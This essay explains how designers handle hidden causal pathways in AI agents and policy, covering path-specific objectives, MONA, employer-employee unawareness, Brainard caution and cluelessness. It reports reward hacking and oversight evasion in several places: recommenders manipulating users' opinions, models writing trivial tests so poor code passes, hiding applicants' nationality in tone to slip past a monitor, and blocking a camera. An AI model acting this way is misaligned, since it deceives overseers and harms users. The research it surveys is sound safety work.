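A designer who has found a hidden effect can also tell the agent about it. This is the best option if the agent shares the designer's goal. At k = 3, the agent cuts its action from 10 to 7 and recovers the full 4.5 lost through its ignorance, as long as the designer removes any compensating term. It can also adjust by itself if k later changes.

Telling the agent about the pathway can make the outcome worse for the designer if the agent's reward differs from the designer's goal and *M* raises that reward. Suppose an agent picks posts for a social media site, its reward is the number of clicks, and *M* is how agitated the users are. The designer cares about the users' well-being. Each unit of agitation raises the agent's reward by 2 but lowers the designer's payoff by 5. Raising agitation by *e* units also reduces the agent's reward by e²/2,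 because provocative posts replace others that users would have clicked on.

An agent that doesn't know agitation brings clicks has no reason to cause any, so it chooses e = 0. Once it knows, it maximises 2e − e²/2 and chooses e = 2. Its reward rises by 2, and the designer loses 10.

The designer may not know how the agent will use the information. If the designer gains 4.5 by telling an agent that shares the designer's goal and loses 10 by telling one that doesn't, telling the agent is worthwhile on average only if the chance that it doesn't share the goal is below 4.5/14.5, or about 31%.

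An agent that learns by trial and error can discover that certain posts lead to more clicks later, even if nobody tells it about the pathway. Rewarding such an agent during training for what happens through *M* is equivalent to telling it about the pathway. The designer therefore needs to work out what the agent would do if it knew.

### When an agent has a reason to influence a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents one method, which uses causal influence diagrams. These are causal diagrams that also mark the agent's decision and its utility, which is whatever the agent maximises. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more utility.

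We can check for one by keeping the agent's best decision and changing only the variable in question, to the value it would have had under some other decision. If the agent's expected utility changes, there is an incentive. If several decisions tie for best, this must hold for all of them. In the example, the agent's best choice is e = 2, which gives it a net gain of 2. If agitation stayed at its e = 0 level but choosing e = 2 still directly reduced the agent's utility by 2, its net gain would be −2. The difference of 4 comes entirely through agitation and corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, measured on the agent's utility instead of the designer's.

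A designer can also use the diagram without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. The designer can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no such chain. Finding a chain shows only that some set of numbers that fits the diagram would produce the incentive, not that the designer's own case has it or how strong it would be.

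It also doesn't show whether the incentive is bad. An official who wants a good harvest and knows that sparrows eat insects has an instrumental control incentive on insects, and so spares the sparrows. The incentive is harmful only when the agent gains from pushing the variable in a direction the designer doesn't want.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what users click on. The system may therefore gain by changing opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts what each user would click on with their original opinions, so changing those opinions no longer increases the system's reward.

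A forum commenter gives an example where this redesign works. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and a user leaves the first time they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. On average, five cat posts get 0.97 clicks and five panda posts get 2. If the system has to assume that opinions don't change, it predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats. Gorman and Stuart Armstrong later criticised the redesign on the same forum, in *Counterfactual control incentives*.

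The prediction has to be about the user's original opinions, which are hard to observe. A model trained on ordinary click records would learn from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were the only post the site offered. The commenter points out that learning from only one post per user would leave much less data and might make the recommendations much worse.

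### An objective that ignores one pathway

If a designer can measure *M* and assign it a value, putting that value into the agent's objective is simpler. A penalty of 2 per unit of agitation would remove all the agent's gain from it. But nobody can easily write down which political opinions a recommender's users should have.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective for such cases that ignores everything the agent achieves through the variable. It calls a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. There may be no acceptable ranking of the variable's values, as with political opinions, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the right one. A reward may also be unenforceable, because the agent could tamper with the mechanism that delivers it. There can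 also be a legal reason, since deliberately influencing an asset's price may be market manipulation.

Let Z be the delicate variable, *a* the action under consideration and ā a default action. Z(ā) is the value Z would have if the agent took the default action. The agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

which is its expected utility when its action has all its usual effects except those that pass through Z. If the decision has later steps, the calculation assumes that the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow, and it sets Z at each later step to the value it would have had after the default action.

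Training an agent this way involves five steps:

1. Divide everything the action might affect into delicate variables and the rest, and draw the diagram.
2. Remove every arrow into the delicate variables from the agent's actions and from anything those actions change. Keep the arrows out of the delicate variables, so that the agent can still respond to them.
3. Forecast how the delicate variables would develop by default. The best way is to simulate a policy the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variables normally change, or assume that they stay as they are now.
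4. For each action the agent might take, calculate its reward in simulation with the delicate variables set to this forecast.
5. Train the agent to maximise that reward.

The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive will return. The simulation is necessary because experiments alone can't measure the effect when a decision has more than one step. Whatever the first action changes then affects the reward both through pathways the objective keeps and through pathways it removes, and no experiment can separate these effects without further assumptions.

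The formula has the same form as V(a₁, M(a₀)), which is what an agent with no *M* in its diagram in effect predicts. A path-specific objective therefore makes an informed agent choose as if it were ignorant:

| The designer's loss | Agent that shares the designer's goal, k = 3 | Agent that gains 2 per unit of M |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know about the pathway | 4.5 | 0 |
| Agent knows about it | 0 | 10 |
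| Agent knows about it but has a path-specific objective | 4.5 | 0 |

Staying silent stops working if the agent discovers the pathway for itself. Telling the agent about the pathway avoids this problem and also lets the agent respond when something else changes *M*.

A path-specific objective also works well with a compensating term. With this objective and a charge of 3 per unit of action, the agent in the running example chooses 7 both before and after it learns k, because it doesn't use its own estimate of the harm. Under an ordinary objective, the agent would count the harm twice after learning k, once through the charge and once through its own estimate. But the designer has to know how much harm the pathway does, so the combination is more useful for crop pests than for political opinions.

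### Ice cream and recommendations

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested the objective in a small simulated world where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate variable.

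An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it sees no gain in barging and goes the long way.

The team then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushed the person into the river. When that happened, it took the short way, which was now open. Its reward averaged 1.43. On a scale that also subtracted 11 for each push, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1. The agent can therefore use a change in the delicate variable without any reason to cause one.

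The other experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. Users' preferences were the delicate variable, so the team calculated the score used to choose which recommenders to copy as if preferences had developed by default.

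Over 2,000 steps, all three kinds of forecast reduced the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Users' loyalty, which the team hadn't treated as delicate, changed about as much as before. Preferences still drifted under every method, and somewhat even when recommendations were completely random.

### The agent no longer protects what it ignores

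The main objection, as the drift suggests, is that an agent with no reason to influence a variable also has no reason to avoid harming it. With a path-specific objective that treats pests as delicate, the agent in the running example chooses 10 even though it knows exactly what the insects will do. At k = 6, this leaves the designer worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept this, and say that the method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut even if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already think critically when influenced from many directions. The software that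 calculates an agent's reward may be stable too, if the designer can isolate it.

They also give an example where stability fails. The content that most interests a user may also radicalise them. A recommender whose only objective is to be interesting would then radicalise people without any incentive to do so. One example can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

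A path-specific objective is suitable when the main danger is deliberate manipulation, but not when the harm is a by-product. All the harm from the sparrow campaign was a by-product, and it came from ignoring the insects.

Armstrong and Gorman raise a different objection, that the agent may keep manipulating the variable even after the redesign. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon was the reason and buy one. To prevent this, the designer scores each match by what the player would have bought if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

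This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive one that is no better. It may fail if the expensive weapon is a mace, because watching a mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. The player's opinion and skill then always change together, so the data can't show which leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes the purchase to skill, it will predict that a player with an unchanged opinion would still buy the mace, so the system will keep promoting maces.

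With enough data, the system might find a few players whose skill changed but whose opinion didn't. But those players are likely to be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on that person.

In the comments on the essay, the developers of the diagrams agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They had already added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name, to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The developers acknowledged that there might be "some interesting subtleties". Armstrong's argument is stronger, because in the mace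 example the redesigned system behaves exactly like the original one. A designer should therefore check what else changes whenever the delicate variable does and, if possible, run experiments that change one without the other.

### Letting an overseer judge the later effects

A path-specific objective requires the designer to name the delicate variable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid this by removing every pathway that runs through later events. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it only on

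r = r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn reward the designer didn't intend. An ordinary agent provably has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent may know how to set up a hack, but it gains nothing now from a payoff that comes later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

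The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

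In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This didn't trigger the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the team swapped the nationalities, performance fell sharply for the ordinary model but not for the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

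The last setting was a grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. When the team added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors it could look far enough ahead to do that without blocking the camera.

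MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In the loan setting, one experiment based MONA's approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite, and the hack returned.

Under MONA, whether the agent accounts for a hidden effect therefore depends on what the overseer knows. Suppose the insects multiply only after the agent has killed the sparrows. An overseer who knows that k is 3 compensates for this with an approval of −3a, and the agent chooses 7. An overseer who doesn't know about the insects gives no such penalty, and the agent chooses 10. An ordinary agent whose reward was the actual harvest could eventually learn to choose 7 by trial and error, even if nobody knew why. A MONA agent can't learn this way, so MONA is a poor choice when the designer can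 measure the true outcome, but it is a good one if the agent could learn to fake the measurement.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback. A MONA agent won't learn strategies that are excellent for reasons the overseer can't see, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected answers. In 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of that time and to study MONA for much more capable ones.

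*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. In the original team's data for the camera task, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval produced no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained model that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best result was no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

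That result is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, because an agent that rarely pushes even one box into the hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated hack. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failure mainly to too little training. We don't yet know whether hacking would return with more training.

### When an employer gains from silence

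In all these cases, the designer keeps a pathway out of the agent's calculation to prevent harm. Economists have studied employers (the designers) who keep employees (the agents) unaware of a pathway because unaware employees are cheaper to motivate.

The main example in Schumacher and Thysen's *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (2022) is a marketer who can make unsolicited sales calls. The calls inform customers about the product, which raises sales, but they also damage the firm's reputation, which lowers sales. The marketer doesn't think about reputation.

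Suppose the calls raise the chance of high sales by 20 percentage points through information and lower it by 10 through reputation. The true effect is an increase of 10 points, but a marketer who always makes the calls and doesn't know about the reputation effect believes it is 20. If making the calls takes effort worth 1 to the marketer, an informed marketer needs a bonus for high sales of at least 1/0.1 = 10, while the uninformed one needs only 1/0.2 = 5.

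The firm gains from this because people dislike uncertain pay. A smaller bonus makes pay less uncertain, so the marketer will accept less pay on average. The marketer is no worse off than if they had turned the job down, because they correctly predict their chance of earning the bonus.

The marketer may still be worse off than if informed. Suppose the marketer doesn't mind uncertainty, the base salary is 0 and can't go lower, and the calls lead to high sales half the time. The informed marketer then earns 5 on average and the ignorant one 2.5, so the firm's gain from not telling the marketer comes from paying the marketer less.

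This is another steady state, because the marketer's sales forecast is wrong only about what would happen without the calls. Even a marketer who sometimes skipped the calls would notice the error only by comparing average sales with and without them, and the marketer's own model gives no reason to make that comparison.

In this example, the firm does better by not telling the marketer about the hidden effect. The firm wants the calls and the effect is harmful, so a marketer who doesn't know about it overrates the calls. If the calls improved the firm's reputation, the marketer would underrate them and need a larger bonus, and the firm would do better to explain. But explaining may not be enough. Schumacher and Thysen cite a study of large Indian textile factories whose managers didn't believe that basic practices such as inventory control would raise productivity. The managers changed their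 minds only after a lot of consulting and after seeing the practices work.

An employee may also be unaware of having a choice. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) models such an employee as working at a default level out of habit, for example by keeping tools in good condition without any reward for it. The firm can leave this effort out of the contract and pay a flat wage. If the contract mentions it, the employee starts to weigh the effort against the reward, and the firm has to pay for incentives.

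The firm does best to say nothing if the employee's default effort is close enough to the ideal level. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this holds for any default between 0.18 and 0.64. If the employee does far too little, the firm gains by explaining the pathway and paying for more effort. It also gains by explaining if the employee does far too much, because the wage must cover the wasted effort.

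The decision also depends on how many employees already know. Those who do can accept the flat wage and then slack off. To prevent this, the firm has to make everyone's pay depend partly on results, which exposes the unaware employees to risk for no benefit. If few employees know, the firm tolerates some slacking and does not tell the others. Once the share who know passes a certain level, the firm usually does better to tell everyone. *Multi-task agency with unawareness* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2014) extends the analysis to jobs with several tasks, where the best contracts can distort the incentives of aware employees as well as unaware ones.

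Employees can also discover the pathway even if the firm doesn't tell them about it. An unaware employee who sees two contracts on offer may wonder why there are two. If 20% of employees are aware at first and a quarter of the others work out the reason, 40% will be aware, which may be enough to make telling everyone the better policy. Employees who already know have no reason to tell the others, since they benefit from the easy terms that the firm offers to the unaware.

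In the 2012 model, nobody is worse off when the firm chooses to stay silent. The firm earns more than it would by telling everyone, aware employees get better terms, and unaware employees do as well as they would elsewhere. Von Thadden and Zhao conclude that a government would have no reason to inform the employees, provided the firm knows every choice open to them.

This depends on the employees knowing how well off they are in the job, even though they don't know they have a choice. People can lose a lot when they don't know about a charge or harm they will bear. Von Thadden and Zhao mention work by Gabaix and Laibson on firms that hide the price of expensive add-ons to a cheap product. Those firms also keep quiet only if enough customers are unaware, but the unaware customers lose money as a result. A worker whose employer doesn't mention that a task damages the worker's health would also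 lose, by accepting a wage that doesn't cover the harm.

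## How to act when the effect stays unknown

An agent may suspect that its action has a hidden effect but be unable to measure it, or have to act before the measurements are in. In the running example, suppose b is 10 and k is equally likely to be 6 or −6. If the agent chooses 10, it gets −10 in one case and 110 in the other, for an average of 50. If it is more cautious and chooses 9, the average falls slightly, to 49.5.

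For any distribution of k that is unrelated to b, the average result is

b·a − a²/2 − E[k]·a.

The best action is b − E[k], which depends on the average of k but not on its spread. If k averages zero, the agent should choose b, whether k is typically about 6 in size or about 600. If b is 10 and hidden effects cause an average harm of 3 per unit, the agent should choose 7, just as it would if it knew that k was 3. A designer can estimate that average from records of similar past actions.

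If k is related to b, the agent needs the average of k for its own value of b. Suppose b is equally likely to be 4 or 16, and k = 0.8(b − 10). Then k averages zero overall, but it is −4.8 when b is 4 and 4.8 when b is 16, so the best actions are 8.8 and 11.2 respectively.

The spread of k does affect the value of learning k. When k is 6 or −6, an agent that knew k would choose 4 or 16 and average 68. Learning k therefore raises the average by 18, which is half the variance of k.

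### Brainard's argument for doing less

Economists have a well-known argument for caution when a policy-maker doesn't know how strongly the economy will respond. It goes back to Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which found that this uncertainty significantly changes the best policy.

Suppose a policy-maker chooses an action a to bring an outcome y as close as possible to a target T, measured by average squared error. Each unit of action raises y by 2 through a known pathway and by u through an unknown one, so y = (2 + u)a. The unknown effect u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

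1. The error is (2a − T) + u·a.
2. Squaring it and averaging gives (2a − T)² + a², because u averages zero and u² averages 1.
3. The slope of this expression is 4(2a − T) + 2a, which is zero at a = 2T/5.

With T = 10, the best action is 4, although 5 would hit the target on average:

| Action | Squared average error, (2a − 10)² | Variance of the outcome, a² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
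| 3 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If the known effect is g per unit and the unknown one has standard deviation σ, the best action is

a = g·T/(g² + σ²).

When σ is as large as g, the agent should do half of what it would do if it were certain.

In both models the unknown effect multiplies the action, so doing more makes the outcome more variable. Their results differ because they score that outcome differently. In the running example, a surprise harm of 10 lowers the score by as much as a surprise benefit of 10 raises it, so the two offset each other. With a squared error, missing by 4 is four times as bad as missing by 2, so variability itself makes the expected score worse. A designer can find out which model applies by asking whether a bad surprise would do more harm than an equally large good surprise would do good. The two may be about equal for a country with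 full granaries, but in a country close to famine, losing a tenth of the harvest does far more harm than gaining a tenth does good.

Uncertainty about something the action doesn't affect is no reason for restraint, even with a squared error. If the outcome is 2a plus a random shock, the shock adds the same amount to the expected squared error at every level of a, so the best action is still 5. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, distinguishes this additive uncertainty from uncertainty about the policy's own effect.

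If the agent can act repeatedly, it can close the gap in stages. Suppose u takes a new, independent value each round. An agent that always aims to close 80% of the remaining gap reduces the expected squared error from 100 to 20 and then to 4. One that aims to close the whole gap each time reduces it to 25 and then to 6.25. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds more generally that gradual adjustment is best in such settings. If u stays the same and nothing else varies, the agent can also work out u from the first step. If the outcome is 12 after 4 units, each unit adds 3, and the agent can then correct its overshoot exactly.

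### When uncertainty calls for more action

Doing less reduces the agent's exposure to an unknown effect only if the effect comes from the action. Suppose a reserve has 10 invasive plants. Removing *a* of them causes a loss of a². Each plant left behind does 1 + u of damage, where u is unknown but the same for every plant, and the loss to the reserve is the square of the total damage.

If u is known to be zero, the total cost is (10 − a)² + a², and the best action is to remove 5 plants. If u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected cost is 2(10 − a)² + a², and the best number to remove rises to about 6.7. The expected cost is then about 66.7, compared with 75 for removing 5. A cautious manager removes more plants because the uncertainty is about the ones that stay.

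Restraint can be right even in the running example if the agent will learn k later and can't undo what it has already done. Let k be 6 or −6 again. An agent that does 10 units at once averages 59, because its result is −10 when k turns out to be 6. An agent that does 4 units, waits to learn k, and adds 12 more if k is −6 averages 68. This assumes that waiting does no harm. If it did enough harm, acting at once would be better.

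All these calculations need an average for the hidden effect, and Brainard's also needs a standard deviation. *Caution and gradualism* acknowledges that the analysis takes the model's structure as given, although there may be much uncertainty about which variables belong in the model. If an agent suspects it is missing something but can't say what, it has no obvious source for either number.

### Do unforeseen consequences cancel out?

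Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out this argument. Actions that affect who will be born have massive consequences that nobody can predict. Many important actions do this, and a great many trivial ones help bring such actions about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

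*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them and then other people they encounter. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can mean that a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of the help.

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that such effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, from about 8 for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000. With 10,000 effects, an action with a known benefit of 1 will cause a net loss almost half the time.

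However, the effects do cancel in expectation, which is what matters for the choice. This is the case where k averages zero. The agent should still choose b, although the actual result will depend mostly on luck.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if applied without restriction. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf and we know only that its cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if we divide them into ten colours, one of which is red.

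Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle of indifference must be right, even if nobody has yet formulated it. We rely on such a principle when we give heads and tails equal chances for a coin we know nothing about, and statisticians rely on one when they begin the analysis of a medical trial with a "flat" prior. It seems to apply to helping the old lady too, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

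Other replies to Lenman don't depend on indifference. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow strategies based on them. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. If our inability to refute the sceptic is no reason to deny that the world exists, our ignorance of consequences should be no reason to deny that they determine what is right. Dorsey's reply defends consequentialism as a theory but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

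### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" and thinks they are harmless. In "complex" cases, we have specific reasons to think the unforeseen effects favour one action, specific reasons to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, directly and through later births, and these effects may well be larger in total than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments don't each have an equivalent on the other side, so an agent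 can't use indifference to assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The line is certainly hard to draw, since helping an old lady might make passers-by more helpful, which would be a systematic effect rather than a random one.

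For complex cases, Greaves explores the idea that an agent should hold a whole set of probability estimates instead of a single one. In the running example, suppose that reasonable estimates of the average k run from −3 to 12. The best action then runs from 13 down to −2. Greaves considers three rules for such an agent:

- Under the liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some other action does better on every estimate. Anything from −2 to 13 is permissible.
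- Under the restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no other action does better on any estimate. Nothing is permissible.
- Under the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether an action is permissible when the estimates disagree about it. Everything from −2 to 13 is indeterminate.

Greaves finds the last of these the most promising, because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. A tie between two equally good options doesn't trouble people in the same way. Adding a penny to one of two equal prizes breaks the tie, but in these choices the estimates still disagree after one action gains a small benefit.

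The rules give little guidance about which action to take, but all of them exclude an action of 15. Narrowing the range of estimates of k can also settle whether to act at all. If the highest reasonable estimate were 4 instead of 12, the best actions would range from 6 to 13, and an action of 6 would be better than doing nothing on every estimate.

Greaves also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to raise taxes has the same structure, and most people make such choices without being paralysed. Either people are wrong to be troubled by the bednets case, or this account of what troubles them is incomplete.

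### Consequences nobody has thought of

The most recent version of the problem concerns unawareness. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues from three premises that concern for the good of all gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone, everywhere, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that idealised self would conclude. Third, our understanding of total consequences is always that coarse.

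DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unforeseen effects cancel in expectation, arguing that discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. But the symmetry may still have held before the discovery. Someone who thinks k is equally likely to be positive or negative can expect a newly found harm to raise the estimate of k by as much as a newly found benefit would lower it.

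A better argument, from DiGiovanni, is that we already have evidence about the effects we are unaware of. That evidence points in several directions, and any exact balance between them would be arbitrary. This is Greaves's complex case again. So the cancellation argument works when the agent has no evidence about the direction of an effect, and fails once it has specific reasons on either side.

A designer can test it by taking a story in which acting does harm and trying to write an equally plausible one in which not acting does the same harm. This is easy for the old lady and the dictator but impossible for sparrows and insects, because sparrows eat insects. A planner who had heard the biologists' warning had no excuse for setting k to zero.

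The unawareness argument is much less of a problem for designers with limited aims. DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare actions when the comparison doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, as is often true of everyday decisions. Someone who cares about the next five harvests has far fewer unknown pathways to consider than someone who cares about all future life.

One commenter replied that cluelessness never makes another action look better, so we might as well do what we were already going to do. DiGiovanni disagrees, because cluelessness removes the reason for that action too. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide the choice.

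In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred 2026, *Results*), and three proposals among the winners directly address how to act.

Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) argues that some actions are ruled out even without precise probabilities. Suppose nobody can say how likely X is. One option pays 40 for certain, another pays 100 if X is true, and a third pays 100 if X is false. Neither gamble beats the certain 40 at every probability of X, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected payoff of 50 whatever the probability, so the certain 40 is ruled out. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable estimate.

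Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that such an action may look terrible on other estimates. In the running example, with k between −3 and 12, every action from −2 to 13 is uniquely best on some estimate, so the rule adds nothing to the liberal rule. Thornley also conceded that comparing each action with slightly larger and smaller versions doesn't work as a quick test for ruling actions out.

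Magnus Vinding proposed grading preferences by degree. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' expected-value ranges by half the combined width of the ranges. In the running example, compared with doing nothing, choosing 5.5 scores about 0.37 and choosing 1 scores about 0.67, although 5.5 has a much better midpoint. The score measures how clearly an action beats the alternative rather than by how much, so a designer shouldn't use it alone to decide how much to do.

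A third approach, called bracketing, is to decide based only on the consequences the agent isn't clueless about. If the agent is clueless about the whole hidden effect, it chooses 10, just as an agent that had never heard of the effect would. In the competition's version, the agent instead considers how each person would fare and adds up only the clear verdicts. A judge doubted that this would give much guidance, since a donation helps some people in the far future and harms others. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

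### Penalties on side effects in AI

AI researchers have tried to write objectives that discourage an agent from causing damage without listing everything it might damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. One way to measure a state's reachability is γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach it and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.729 and an unreachable one scores 0. A robot that breaks a vase can never return to any state with the vase intact, so it receives a large penalty, whereas a robot that moves the vase receives a small one.

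*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) generalises this. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. The agent is penalised for how much an action changes its ability to pursue these rewards, whether that ability rises or falls. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis on the method, reports that agents in simple environments still did their main task and avoided side effects, although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

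Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended the method to SafeLife, a set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a small disturbance can spread. They were surprised to find that an agent could complete its task and avoid many side effects by preserving its ability to pursue a single random reward. Preserving this ability is useful for a reason similar to that for doing 4 units and waiting. If the designer has specified the wrong reward, an agent that has kept its options open can still pursue the right one after a correction.

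Setting a penalty of this kind also means guessing the average hidden effect. In the running example, a penalty of 3 per unit of action leads the agent to choose 7, which is ideal if k is 3. If the hidden effect is instead a benefit of 3 per unit, the best action is 13 and choosing 7 gives a loss of 18, compared with 4.5 without the penalty. The case for a general penalty is therefore strongest where hidden effects tend to be harmful or where the action can't be undone.

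### Variables the agent doesn't represent

If an agent calculates the penalty from its own model, and the model has no insects in it, then the penalty for killing sparrows leaves out any effect on insects. The penalty may still help by accident, because the model does contain sparrows. Wiping them out makes states with sparrows unreachable, which is penalized, so the agent kills fewer. But the penalty would not discourage an action whose only lasting damage was to the insects' other predators, if those were missing from the model too.

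An agent that learns from experience can do better. Suppose one auxiliary reward depends on the size of later harvests, and training lasts long enough for the insects to multiply. The agent will learn that killing sparrows reduces how much of that reward it can get, and the penalty will reflect this even though the agent has no representation of insects. This works only if the missing variable affects something the agent observes, and does so during training.

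The designer can also add a compensating term based on outside measurements of the variable, but only if somebody knows what to measure. The same limit applies to methods in which the agent asks a person which side effects are acceptable, such as those of Zhang, Durfee and Singh (cited by Saisubramanian and colleagues), because the agent can't ask about a variable it has never represented.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. It replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent operates, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows measures other than the agent's estimates of future reward. But the weight can't adjust in response to a harm that none of the measures detect.

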